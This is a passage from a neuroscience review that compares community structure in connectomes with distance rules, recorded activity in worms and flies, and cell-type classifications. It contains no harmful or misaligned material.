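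The mouse's axons are shorter than the macaque's, but its cortical areas are also closer together, with an average distance of 4.54 mm compared with 26.35 mm. At these average distances, the rule gives 3% of its zero-distance value in the mouse (e^(−3.5)) and 0.7% in the macaque (e^(−5.0)). This helps to explain why the mouse has more links between distant areas and why its groups are less distinct.

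Under this rule, deleting weak links can also make a smooth decline with distance look like separate communities. For example, four areas might lie in a row, 5 mm apart, with connection strengths that depend only on distance. With the macaque's λ, the relative strengths are 0.39 for neighbours, 0.15 for areas 10 mm apart and 0.06 for the areas at the two ends. The even spacing gives no reason to split the row, and dividing it into two pairs gives a weighted Q of only 0.01. If a researcher keeps only the links between neighbours and counts them equally, Q for the same division rises to 0.17.

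Something similar could happen in real data, since weak links tend to be long. When Markov and colleagues kept only the strongest 24% of the macaque's links, the remaining links had an average length of 16 mm, while the deleted ones averaged 27 mm.

### What distance alone can reproduce

Horvát and colleagues tested how much of the network follows from distance, using a model with one adjustable parameter, λ, and the real distances between areas. The model draws an axon length from the exponential distribution, picks at random a pair of areas about that far apart, and adds a connection between them in a random direction. It repeats this until the artificial graph is as dense as the real one. Pairs picked many times get strong links.

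In the macaque, the distance model reproduces how often different patterns of connections among three areas occur, and it produces a densely connected core. The core of the real graph has 17 of the 29 areas, with 92% of the possible links among them. The real graph also has 13 sets of ten areas in which every area links to every other. The distance model produces a similar number, but a model that ignores distance produces no fully connected sets of eight or more areas.

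The mouse test used an earlier graph with a density of 68%, well below the 97% that Gămănuţ and colleagues later reported. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* finds that the approach also accounts for many features of the connections between regions of the fly's brain.

These results are less informative about communities. Horvát and colleagues write that the spatial clustering of areas in the macaque model strongly resembles the functional layout of the cortex. *Predictability of cortico-cortical connections in the mammalian brain* lists hierarchical modularity among the features that earlier researchers took as signs of nonrandom organisation, and argues that the distance rule captures most of them. Neither statement gives the share of the real graph's modularity that remains after accounting for distance. Running the same community search on the real graph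 and on several thousand model graphs would give that share, and an adjusted Rand index would measure how well their communities match.

Beating a model that ignores distance is also an easy test, because almost any rule that favours short connections would pass it. *A Predictive Structural Model of the Primate Connectome* compared distance with similarity in cortical thickness and similarity in cellular structure. Similarity in cellular structure had the strongest and most consistent influence on which areas connect, and combining it with distance predicted very accurately whether links exist. *Generative models for network neuroscience* concludes that simple spatial models are not enough, partly because some parts of the cortex have wiring that uses unusually large amounts of resources.

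Distance probably explains much of the clustering in cortex, but not all of the wiring. Even if it explained all of it, a community of neighbouring areas could still share a function, because the model uses the areas' real positions and visual areas mostly lie next to other visual areas. The distance rule only means that a high Q, by itself, is not evidence of a special plan for keeping functions separate.

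### Evidence for cortical modules

The match between groups and known functions is the best reason to take cortical modules seriously. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* recounts how researchers divided a graph of 53 areas of cat cortex into four groups. These closely match the visual areas, the auditory areas, the areas for touch and movement, and the frontal and limbic areas. The graph combines many published studies and contains 30% of the possible connections. It may separate so cleanly partly because those studies missed weak connections.

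An early map of mouse cortex, based on only 240 connections, also showed clear groups. According to *Connectomes*, it divided the cortex into eight subnetworks: four for touch and movement, two along the middle of the brain and two along its sides. These groups are not necessarily wrong just because the map was sparse. A later study, *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network*, describes a dense network that still contains subnetworks for different streams of visual processing. High density rules out cleanly separated modules, but it allows groups that differ in the strength of their connections.

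In *Projection-defined modules reveal mouse motor cortex architecture* (September 2026), Falasconi, Kanodia and colleagues use a different criterion. They divide the motor cortex into 16 modules according to where each part sends axons below the cortex. Like the 17 clusters in the fly's neck, each module groups members that have similar partners.

The 16 modules also differ in their connections with other cortical areas and in their mix of cell types. These differences are stronger evidence for the modules than a high Q, because Falasconi and colleagues did not use those properties to define them. They make the modules credible as anatomical units, but only experiments, such as silencing one module, could establish that they are also functional units.

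### False connections in human maps

Researchers cannot inject tracers into living people, so they map human connections with diffusion MRI. The scanner measures the directions water moves in each voxel, a small cube of tissue. Water moves more easily along axons than across them, so tractography software can join the directions from voxel to voxel into lines. *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* stresses that these lines are reconstructions rather than axons. The lines also do not show which end sends the signal.

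The software can draw connections that do not exist, a problem that Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) examined in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*. It arises when two bundles of axons run side by side through the same voxels and then separate. The scan shows two ways in and two ways out but not which belong together, so four routes fit the scan, and two of them are false. With three bundles, six of the nine possible routes are false.

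Such bottlenecks are common. *Prevalence of white matter pathways coming into a single white matter voxel* estimates that 50% to 70% of the separate fibre directions that a scan detects within voxels contain more than one bundle. This is a minimum because it counts only well-known bundles.

Later tests compared tractography with tracers in the same macaque brains. *Mesoscale Brain Mapping* describes the IronTract challenge, in which teams tuned their software on one injection site and then applied it to another. The challenge produced recommendations for better practice, and newer methods separate crossing fibres more reliably, but errors remained common where bundles branch, fan out or turn.

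These errors can blur communities by adding false links between distant areas, or make them look too separate by missing long links. A resemblance between human wiring communities and networks of areas that are active together is therefore hard to interpret. The wiring may produce the shared activity, but a distance model could produce much the same resemblance if neighbouring areas have both similar activity and many short connections. Tracers measure connections more directly, so the animal data are a better basis for judging how modular the cortex is.

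### A cubic millimetre of neurons

Maps of areas cannot show whether neurons with similar functions connect to each other. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents data from the MICrONS project, in which researchers recorded how neurons responded in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. Researchers can now use these data to check both whether two particular neurons connect and whether they respond to the same things.

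*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) uses these data to study like-to-like connection, the tendency of neurons with similar responses to connect with each other. This links wiring to function more directly than matching communities to area names does, because it compares the connections between each pair of neurons with the recorded activity of those same neurons.

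Distance complicates the comparison at this scale as well. Horvát and colleagues used tracer injections in the mouse's primary visual area to estimate a decay rate, λ, of 4.61 per millimetre for connections that stay within the grey matter, which holds the cell bodies. At that rate, connections half a millimetre long are about 10% as common as the shortest ones, and those a millimetre long about 1%. If nearby neurons also tend to respond alike, short axons alone would make it appear that neurons connect because their responses are similar. Evidence for a separate wiring rule based on response similarity has to come from pairs of neurons that had a similar opportunity to connect.

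Short axons can produce apparent communities among neurons too. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* simulated networks in which nearby neurons connect more often. These formed many more tight local groups than networks that kept each neuron's number of connections but ignored position. A high Q in a cubic millimetre of cortex would therefore be weak evidence of anything beyond short axons.

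Neurons can follow a strong like-to-like rule without forming modules. Suppose each neuron responds best to an edge at a particular angle and connects with the neurons whose preferred angles are closest to its own. The angles form a continuous circle, so the wiring does too, and like the ring of 200 nodes described earlier, it can have a high Q without any real groups. A neuron's preferred angle could be predicted from those of its partners, but the boundaries between communities could fall anywhere on the circle.

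## Whether wiring communities match recorded activity in worms and flies

Wiring communities would reveal more about function if their members were also active together or passed signals mainly to one another. Researchers can check this in a small piece of mouse cortex and for almost every neuron in the worm's head. The most direct comparison in the worm found little agreement between communities in the wiring and in the recorded signals, except that the neurons of the pharynx form much the same community in both. The wiring does predict some features of activity, but the most useful predictors are shared inputs and highly connected neurons.

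### Correlations and responses to stimulation

To record many neurons at once, researchers give them a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, a sign that the neuron is active. They can then measure functional connectivity by leaving the animal undisturbed and calculating how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together. They can also measure signal propagation by activating one neuron, usually by making it sensitive to light and shining light on it, and seeing which others respond.

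The two measures can give different results for the same wiring. In the earlier four-neuron example, A excites both B and C, so B and C tend to be active together even though only two synapses link them. Stimulating B would activate D but not C, which shows that B does not drive C. Stimulating A would also activate D, although no synapse runs from A to D, because the response includes signals that arrive by any route.

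Recordings of undisturbed animals are closer to natural behaviour, but they provide no information about neurons that are silent during the recording. They can also make neurons with few direct connections look related. In the worm, much spontaneous activity follows commands for crawling forward, crawling backward and turning, even when the animal is held still, and this brain-wide pattern produces correlations between many such neurons. Stimulation can identify cause and effect and test silent neurons, but activating one neuron at a time is unnatural and misses effects that need several inputs at once.

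### The signal propagation atlas

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons one by one in the heads of 113 worms. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, they aimed a neuron-sized spot of light at one cell and recorded activity in the others. They used coloured labels to identify the neurons, so they could combine results from different worms.

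The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. The number of recordings per pair ranged from 1 to 59. A pair counts as functionally connected if the second neuron responded reliably when the first was stimulated, and only 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those measured, did. A separate test identified pairs in which the second neuron reliably failed to respond. Many pairs passed neither test.

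Neurons directly connected in the wiring diagram were more likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell with each extra step between them. But functionally connected neurons were 2.1 steps apart on average, and a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably failed to respond.

Randi and colleagues also simulated the responses that the wiring should produce through all routes. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

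The atlas has already helped researchers study why a touch normally makes a worm back away, but not when the worm is in the middle of a turn. The Simons Foundation's *New Efforts to Relate Brain Structure and Function Reveal Surprising Properties* (2022) reports that Andrew Leifer's laboratory, which made the atlas, tried to trace how the circuits for touch and turning interact. There were so many routes in the wiring that the researchers could not tell which ones mattered. Using stimulation, they then found that a neuron in one circuit inhibits a neuron in the other, although no synapse connects the two directly.

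### Twenty wiring communities and six signalling communities

Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) turned the atlas into a graph and compared its communities with those of the wiring (*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, published in *PRX Life* in September 2025).

Both graphs cover the same 188 head neurons and record only whether an edge exists. In the wiring graph, an edge means at least one synapse or gap junction in any of four worm connectomes. In the signalling graph, it means a reliable response in the atlas, so an unmeasured pair counts the same as a pair with no response. Dvali and colleagues fitted a nested, degree-corrected block model to each graph, sampled many good divisions and assigned each neuron to the community it belonged to most often.

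| | Wiring | Signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Directed edges | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Share of possible edges | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |
| Neurons per community | 1 to 20 | 17 to 47 |
| Left-right pairs kept together for each pair split | 38 | 2 |
| Neurons in the rich club | 15 | 16 |

The adjusted Rand index between the two divisions is 0.105. It could not have reached 1, because the divisions have such different numbers of communities. Even if every wiring community fitted entirely inside one signalling community, the index would be only about 0.45 for groups of these sizes. The agreement is therefore low, but not quite as low as 0.105 makes it look.

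Much of that agreement comes from the pharynx. The wiring analysis puts all 20 pharyngeal neurons in one community, and 15 of them make up most of a 17-neuron signalling community. Without those 20 neurons, the index recalculated from the published membership lists is about 0.06. Only seven of the 120 possible pairings between a wiring community and a signalling community overlap significantly more than chance predicts.

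Dvali and colleagues also forced the two graphs to have equal numbers of communities. Dividing the wiring into six, the number the block model had found in the signals, gave an index of 0.002. Dividing the signals into 20, the number it had found in the wiring, gave 0.014. The index can come much closer to 1 when the numbers are equal, so these results strengthen the case that the communities differ. The test is still imperfect, because forcing a different number of communities on a graph may describe it poorly.

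The wiring graph has almost three times as many edges as the signalling graph, which might explain why it has more communities. To test this, Dvali and colleagues first kept only connections with an average of at least 1.25 synapses. This thinned the wiring graph to the density of the signalling graph, but it still had 16 communities. They then accepted less certain responses until the signalling graph was as dense as the full wiring graph, and it still had six communities. Stricter thresholds for both graphs gave similar results. In all three controls, the pharynx remained the clear match.

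The pharynx's isolation probably explains this, because synaptic signals can leave it only through the RIP neurons. Even so, its signalling community has many more links to other communities than expected from the wiring. More of these links run outward than inward, and Dvali and colleagues suggest that the pharynx may send information about feeding to the rest of the brain.

The other signalling communities also make some biological sense, even where they don't match the wiring. One contains all but one of the interneurons for locomotion, together with most of the neurons that sense smells and other chemicals at the front of the head. Dvali and colleagues suggest that this community captures a route from sensing to movement. The wiring analysis separates these sensory neurons from the interneurons, much as sorting cells by type would.

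### Different hubs

Each graph also has a rich club, but the two clubs share only AVEL and AVER, the left and right AVE neurons, which help drive backward movement. Across all 188 neurons, a neuron's number of wiring connections correlates only weakly with its number of signalling connections (r = 0.22). The wiring rich club consists mostly of interneurons, whereas the signalling rich club has similar numbers of sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons.

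This comparison needs more caution than the one between communities. A neuron's number of signalling connections correlates strongly with how often the researchers observed it (r = 0.71), since more observations make it easier to detect a reliable response. Dvali and colleagues report that the rich-club neurons have far more connections than this trend predicts, and that many frequently observed neurons are not in the club. These findings support the conclusion that the neurons they identified belong in the club. They are weaker evidence that wiring hubs missing from the signalling club, such as AVA, don't belong in it, because some of those neurons might have qualified with more observations.

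### Signals that take several steps

Part of the mismatch arises because the two graphs measure different things. In the four-neuron example, the signalling graph has an edge from A to D that the wiring graph lacks. In a whole brain, many such edges would run between wiring communities, making those communities less distinct in the signalling graph. The two graphs could therefore have different communities even if the wiring determined every signal.

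A fairer test would use the wiring to simulate each neuron's effects on the others, turn the results into a graph and compare its communities with the measured ones. Randi and colleagues found that simulated and measured responses agreed poorly, which suggests that a simple model would fail this test, but a better one might pass. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a later model from Leifer's laboratory that was trained on part of the atlas. It predicted other responses well when its connections followed the real wiring and poorly when they were scrambled.

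### Signals outside synapses

Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* to measure the effect of neuropeptides and other signals that bypass synapses. The mutation disrupts the release of the packets that carry many of these signals.

The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few, weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating RID activated the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB, none of which it contacts directly. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, so the combined evidence from genes, wiring and intervention suggests that RID activates them through peptides.

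A search of the whole atlas found 53 pairs, only 4% of the functionally connected pairs, that responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss pairs that communicate both through synapses and outside them. The mutants' responses also matched the wiring better than normal worms' responses did, but the match was still poor. Signals outside synapses therefore explain some of the mismatch, but probably far from all of it.

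*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez et al., 2023) presents a draft map of where neuropeptide signals could travel, based on anatomy and on which neurons make each peptide and which have a matching receptor. The network is dense, and its large core contains three communities of neurons with similar inputs. The Transmitter reports that neurons have more peptide links than synaptic ones on average. But a peptide and a matching receptor show only that a signal is possible, so the map is better for choosing pairs to test than for estimating how much communication bypasses synapses.

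Monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, form a different pattern. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) found that the likely monoamine network is star-shaped, with a few interconnected hubs that broadcast widely. Clustering the synapses alone would not reveal these hubs.

The pharynx also fits this explanation. The Simons Foundation reports that signals outside synapses are less common there and that its wiring and signals match more closely. But the pharynx is also the most isolated part of the wiring, so we can't tell from it whether isolation or the scarcity of signals outside synapses matters more.

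### Synapses with no visible effect

Some connections in the wiring may do nothing under the conditions of the experiment. The receiving neuron may lack the right receptor, or the synapse may work only when the animal is hungry or aroused. Mice appear to have many such silent synapses. In the worm, many directly connected pairs of neurons reliably failed to respond, which is consistent with this idea.

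But a missing response does not prove that a synapse is silent, because excitation by one route may cancel inhibition by another. The method also probably undercounts inhibition, because a neuron that is already quiet cannot become much quieter. Randi and colleagues classified 11% of functional connections as inhibitory and regard this as a minimum. If inhibitory neurons are concentrated in certain communities, the signalling graph could be missing some of those communities' links.

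### Variation and measurement error

Both graphs combine data from different worms. The wiring graph merges four connectomes and links two neurons if even one connectome has a single synapse between them. The atlas combines data from 113 other worms. Responses to the same stimulation varied between animals and even between trials in the same animal, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition. If different worms use partly different routes, the combined graph would not match any individual worm.

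Randi and colleagues also added many genes to the worms in the atlas to make their neurons glow and respond to light. These worms moved at about 0.02 mm per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Some neurons in a crowded part of the head were hard to tell apart, and misidentifying them would assign responses to the wrong cells.

The left-right neuron pairs give some indication of how much these problems matter. Partners usually have similar wiring, gene expression and activity, so they should share a signalling community. The ratio of pairs kept together to pairs split was 38 to 1 for the wiring communities but only 2 to 1 for the signalling communities. Dvali and colleagues plausibly suggest that small left-right differences add up as signals travel over several steps. However, measurement error would produce the same pattern, because it affects the two partners independently.

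Dvali and colleagues' controls vary the thresholds but use the same pooled worms. Splitting the atlas into two sets of worms and clustering each separately would show how reproducible the signalling communities are. The index of 0.105 between wiring and signals would be fairly good if the two sets agreed at only 0.2, but if they agreed at 0.8, the mismatch would almost certainly be real.

### Wiring features that predict activity

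In *A set of hub neurons and non-local connectivity features support global brain dynamics*, Uzel, Kato and Zimmer (2022) compared many features of the connectome with correlations in activity across the whole nervous system of undisturbed worms. Here too, direct connections predicted the correlations only weakly, but other features of the wiring did better. According to the Simons Foundation, gap junctions were slightly better predictors than chemical synapses, and the number of synapses between two neurons made no difference.

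Similar inputs were much more informative. Two neurons on opposite sides of the brain that had similar inputs but no connection to each other were often more correlated than two that were directly connected. B and C in the four-neuron example are related in this way. This suggests that grouping neurons by similar partners, as a block model can, should predict correlations better than grouping them by dense connections. However, Uzel and colleagues tested features of pairs and small sets of neurons, so their results do not show that any particular grouping of the worm's neurons predicts correlations well.

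They also found that connections with the wiring's hub neurons accounted for much of the predictive power. When they inhibited several hubs at once, correlations across the brain broke down. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the correlations alone, but it supports the importance of hubs, which often connect different communities, more than the importance of the communities themselves.

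The finding that wiring hubs are mostly not signalling hubs does not necessarily contradict this, because inhibiting several neurons that are already active is a different test from briefly activating one. A neuron may be necessary for coordinating the brain even if it cannot set off many responses alone. Randi and colleagues reported a result compatible with this possibility when they used the atlas to predict correlations in undisturbed worms. Their predictions were better than those based on the wiring, and improved markedly when they drove a particular set of six neurons in the simulation instead of all of them.

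### Symmetry in the circuit for backward movement

Another way to use shared inputs is to look for neurons whose inputs have the same structure at every step back through the wiring, an arrangement called a fibration symmetry. In theory, such neurons can have identical activity even if they are not connected to each other. In the four-neuron example, B and C would have this symmetry if every connection counted equally and the weak link from C to B were absent, because each would then receive a single input, from A.

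Avila, Augusto and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and synchronization from whole-neural activity in C. elegans connectome*, applied this idea to 21 neurons involved in backward movement. They recorded eight immobilised worms for ten minutes each and grouped the neurons by how closely their activity matched, combining results from 44 measures of synchrony and two clustering methods. Their preferred division had seven groups.

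Real connectomes rarely have exact symmetries, so Avila and colleagues calculated the smallest number of connections they would have to add or remove to make the wiring fit these groups. In the example, the only change would be to delete the link from C to B. They limited changes to 25% of the connections, an estimate of how much the wiring differs between animals. They then shuffled the neurons' names and repeated the calculation 1,000 times, accepting a result only if at least 95% of the shuffled versions needed more changes.

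The shuffling shows that the recorded groups fit the real wiring better than arbitrary groups would. But the result is not a prediction, because Avila and colleagues used the recorded activity to decide how to edit the wiring. They also chose the division with the lowest p-value from several candidates, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. A real test would be to use the edited wiring to predict synchrony in worms they had not recorded, or to check whether other connectomes contain the proposed changes.

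### Communities in simulated and recorded activity

*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports functional communities that match some known circuits. The neurons for forward and backward locomotion were mostly in separate communities, while those for sensing chemicals and touch were spread over several. Gap junctions had the most influence on which neurons shared a community. Stimulating these sensory circuits synchronised the network more than stimulating the locomotion circuits.

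All of this activity was simulated from the wiring. The study shows what activity the connectome could produce if the model's assumptions are right, but not whether living worms have these communities. The main results held when the researchers used different estimates of which synapses excite and which inhibit. The next step would be to compare the simulated communities with those in the atlas, neuron by neuron.

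*Network modularity reveals context and state-dependent reorganization of time-varying functional connectivity* (Moon, Liang and colleagues, 2025) looked for communities in recorded activity. When worms smelled food, the links between communities of locomotion interneurons changed, but the communities did not reorganise. Silencing certain hub neurons made the communities in whole-brain activity much less stable, which agrees with Uzel and colleagues' result.

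Activity communities can therefore persist across situations while the relations between them change. The wiring stays nearly constant over such short periods, so it cannot alone show how the communities are related at a given time. Pooling all conditions may also hide agreement between wiring and activity that exists in only one of them.

### Evidence from the fly

Fly researchers have tested far fewer pairs of neurons. The Simons Foundation describes a 2018 experiment in which Romain Franconville, Vivek Jayaraman and colleagues tested 70 pairs of cells by activating one cell and recording the other. Many fewer pairs responded than the anatomy suggested. The researchers had kept the stimulation weak to reveal only direct connections, so they could have missed weak synapses and responses that need several inputs at once.

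A male fly's courtship song alternates between a steady hum, called sine song, and a series of pulses. Earlier work suggested that the female's brain processes the two in separate streams. To test this, Christa Baker and colleagues measured which song each type of auditory neuron preferred and compared the results with the connections among more than 500 neurons in the FlyWire map. Many neurons had mixed preferences, and neurons with different preferences were densely interconnected.

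The wiring still predicted how the neurons responded to sound, so a wiring diagram can evidently help predict activity even in a circuit with no clear modules. But this was a single sensory circuit, where the signals had a known starting point. Prediction is probably harder for neurons deep in the brain, whose activity depends on many sources. It isn't always reliable near the senses either, since some cells in the fly's visual system don't respond as the connectome predicts.

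These results do not show whether wiring and activity agree better in flies than in worms. The test of 70 fly pairs covered direct connections, while the worm atlas includes signals that travel by any route. Mala Murthy, whose laboratory ran the hearing study, told the Simons Foundation that signals outside synapses may help a small nervous system do more with few neurons, while larger ones can have more specific wiring. If so, the fly's synapses should predict its activity better than the worm's do, but testing that would require stimulating both animals in the same way.

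Recordings of whole brain regions would make the comparison even harder. If two neurons in different regions carry the same signal, but each also has independent noise with three times the signal's variance, their activity has a correlation of 0.25. Averaging 100 such neurons in each region raises the correlation between the regions to 0.97, although no individual neuron has become more predictable. Movement can raise the correlation between regions further by activating many of them at once, whether or not they are connected.

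Wiring could therefore match activity closely across regions of the fly's brain but poorly across its individual neurons. Averaging the worm data within each ganglion and repeating the comparison would show how much of any difference between the species comes from comparing regions in one and neurons in the other.

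## Cell types and communities as two ways to group neurons

Most community-detection methods look for neurons that connect with each other. Biologists more often sort neurons into cell types, whose members have similar shapes and partners, usually express the same genes, and recur from one animal to the next. Members of a type need not connect with each other. In the worm, similar inputs predicted correlated activity better than direct connections did, so types may reveal more about function than densely connected groups do. Fly researchers can now test this idea on thousands of types.

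### One circuit copied many times

The fly's eye has about 800 facets, and the optic lobe behind it (the part of the brain that processes vision) repeats much the same circuit in about 800 columns. In *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024) reduce one piece of this circuit to two rules: photoreceptors connect to L1 cells, and L1 cells connect to Mi1 cells.

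A simplified version has three columns, each with one cell of types E, F and G. In every column, E makes ten synapses onto F, and F makes ten onto G. E cells receive nothing here and G cells send nothing, so the matrix omits their empty columns and rows:

| from / to | F1 | F2 | F3 | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
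| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| F3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The nine neurons fall into three groups in two quite different ways:

| Division | Synapses inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| By column: {E1, F1, G1}, {E2, F2, G2}, {E3, F3, G3} | 60 of 60 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| By type: {E1, E2, E3}, {F1, F2, F3}, {G1, G2, G3} | 0 of 60 | 1/4 | −0.25 |

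No two neurons share a group in both divisions, so the adjusted Rand index between them is −0.33, which is worse than chance. Both divisions are still correct, because columns group cells that handle light from the same point, and types group cells that do the same job at different points. With 800 columns, dividing by column would give 800 groups of three neurons, and dividing by type would give three groups of 800.

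Real columns are less separate than this, because larger neurons collect signals from many of them. But the MC61 cells in the hemibrain, described earlier, are also a single type spread over many small communities.

### How researchers assign types

Neurons were first grouped into types by shape. The program NBLAST scores how closely two neurons match in position and branching, and people check the best matches by eye. This works well when cells of the same type overlap in space, but poorly when they repeat across different columns.

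Connections can identify such cells if we count each neuron's synapses with types instead of individual cells, as Matsliah and colleagues do. Comparing individual partners would not work, because E1 connects only to F1 and E2 only to F2. With 227 types, every neuron gets a list of 454 numbers, half for its outputs and half for its inputs. All three E cells have the same list, with ten synapses onto type F and nothing else.

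They compare two lists with the weighted Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (sum of the smaller entries)/(sum of the larger entries)

If one E cell makes ten synapses onto F cells, and another makes eight onto F cells and two onto G cells, the distance is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

This method requires an initial set of types. Matsliah and colleagues started with types that people had recognised by shape, clustered the lists, split or merged types accordingly, and then recalculated the lists and repeated the process. Almost every cell is closest to its own final type, but this self-consistency is a weak test because the procedure was designed to produce it. The cells' positions are a better test because the lists contain no coordinates. The cells of most types cover the visual field fairly evenly, as they should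 if each type does one job everywhere.

Winding and colleagues relied more heavily on connections in the larva. They sorted synapses into four kinds by whether each end is on an axon or a dendrite. About two-thirds run from an axon to a dendrite, a quarter run from one axon to another, and the rest run from a dendrite to either an axon or another dendrite. They treated each kind as a separate graph of the same neurons, summarised each neuron's place in all four graphs as a set of coordinates, and clustered the neurons by those coordinates. The finest level of the clustering has 93 types, averaging about 27 neurons each.

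Olfactory projection neurons, for example, carry smell signals to higher parts of the brain in parallel, so a search for densely connected groups could easily split them among several. Neurons in the same cluster also had similar shapes, with an average NBLAST score of 0.80 compared with 0.5 by chance, even though the clustering used no information about shape. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because a neuron can only connect with cells that its branches reach. The data come from a single larva, so they cannot show how many of the 93 types would recur in another.

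### Types that did not recur in a second fly

In the adult fly, researchers have checked for recurrence. The team behind the hemibrain map had proposed 5,235 types based on shape, most of them new and derived from one side of one fly's brain. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, treated each type as a prediction and looked for it on both sides of the FlyWire brain:

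| Result in FlyWire | Hemibrain types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found as a distinct type | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

Schlegel and colleagues estimate that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire, so the neurons themselves were not missing. The problem was where to draw the lines between similar types, and it is only partly explained by the hemibrain cutting off some neurons. The hemibrain team had also used connections to split some types more finely, and only 14% of the resulting 640 types recurred in FlyWire.

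The same caution applies to communities, because a detailed grouping of one animal's wiring may partly reflect features peculiar to that individual. No one has yet run a comparable test on the 17 clusters and 13 networks in BANC.

Schlegel and colleagues responded by requiring a cell type to recur across brains. Each neuron in a type must resemble a particular set of neurons in another fly more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own brain. To apply this definition, they clustered neurons from three hemispheres together, two from FlyWire and one from the hemibrain, and took the smallest clusters that contained roughly equal numbers from each. For example, each hemisphere has six AOTU063 neurons of similar shape. Their connections divide them into two groups, and each group has the same number of cells in all three hemispheres, so they treated the split as real.

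The resulting catalogue has 8,453 types and covers 96% of FlyWire's neurons. More than half of the types are new, and many of these lie outside the region the hemibrain covers, so they are based only on the two hemispheres of one brain. To test how reliable such types are, Schlegel and colleagues compared typing with and without the hemibrain for 25 families of neurons found in both maps. When they added the hemibrain as a third hemisphere, 70% of the types either stayed the same or only had to be merged or split.

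Connections between types also recur. A type-to-type connection with more than ten synapses in one hemisphere had a better than 90% chance of appearing in the other two. Only 16% of connections are this strong, but they contain about 79% of the synapses. A graph of types is thus a good summary in the sense set out at the start, because it is compact and describes a second animal fairly well. In the optic lobe, it reduces the matrix for 38,500 neurons from about 1.5 billion entries to 51,529 entries.

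### Why experimenters work with types

Researchers map a fly connectome from a dead animal, so to find out what one of its neurons does, they have to find that neuron's counterpart in a living fly. They usually do this by cell type, using driver lines, which are strains of flies with a genetic switch that turns on only in certain neurons. Crossing a driver line with another strain can make those neurons glow when active, respond to light or fall silent. Researchers can then repeat the same experiment on one type in hundreds of flies.

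In much of the brain, studying cell types is close to studying single neurons. Among the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched across brains, 59% have just one cell on each side.

Researchers usually cannot target a community genetically the way they can target a cell type, because the community's neurons belong to different types and need not share a genetic marker. Silencing a whole community could require combining many driver lines. Even targeting a single type can be imprecise, since many lines label several types at once.

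### Predicting what visual neurons detect

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used cell types to predict the function of unrecorded neurons. These included the three Dm3 types in the optic lobe, each with dendrites pointing in a different direction. Their strongest input comes from Tm1, a type with one cell per column. Each Tm1 cell responds mainly to light from about one facet of the eye.

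Seung found the Tm1 cells that connect to each Dm3 cell and plotted their synapse counts on a hexagonal map of the eye. The inputs form a strip, typically about four times as long as it is wide. Strips for the three Dm3 types lie along the three axes of the hexagonal grid. If a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs, it should respond best to a dark bar or edge at the same angle as its strip. Three TmY types, which exchange signals with the Dm3 cells, also have elongated inputs and should prefer other angles.

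Types help here because averaging over 1,273 Dm3 cells reveals a pattern that is noisy in individual cells. But the prediction also depends on which Tm1 cells connect to which Dm3 cells. A matrix of types combines cells from all columns, so it would show only that Tm1 connects to Dm3 and would lose the strips.

Some evidence already supports this reading. The neuron type LC15 receives input from all three TmY types, so it should respond to bars at any angle, and earlier recordings found that it does. Those recordings are a weaker test than new ones would be, because they already existed. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes the same arrangement of Dm3 and TmY cells in a male fly, so the wiring is not unique to one animal, although this does not show what the cells detect.

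More recently, Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, compared connectome data with recorded responses from over 90 types in the fly's visual system, and emphasised the importance of a neuron's few strong connections. The wiring accurately predicted orientation preferences, which supports the general approach and makes Seung's prediction more plausible. The decisive test is whether each Dm3 type responds best at its own predicted angle.

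Seung's further predictions, about how surrounding parts of the image alter a cell's response, are less certain because they depend on pathways with several steps. Excitation and inhibition can overlap along these pathways, and synapse counts are only a rough guide to connection strength.

### Inferring functions with a language model

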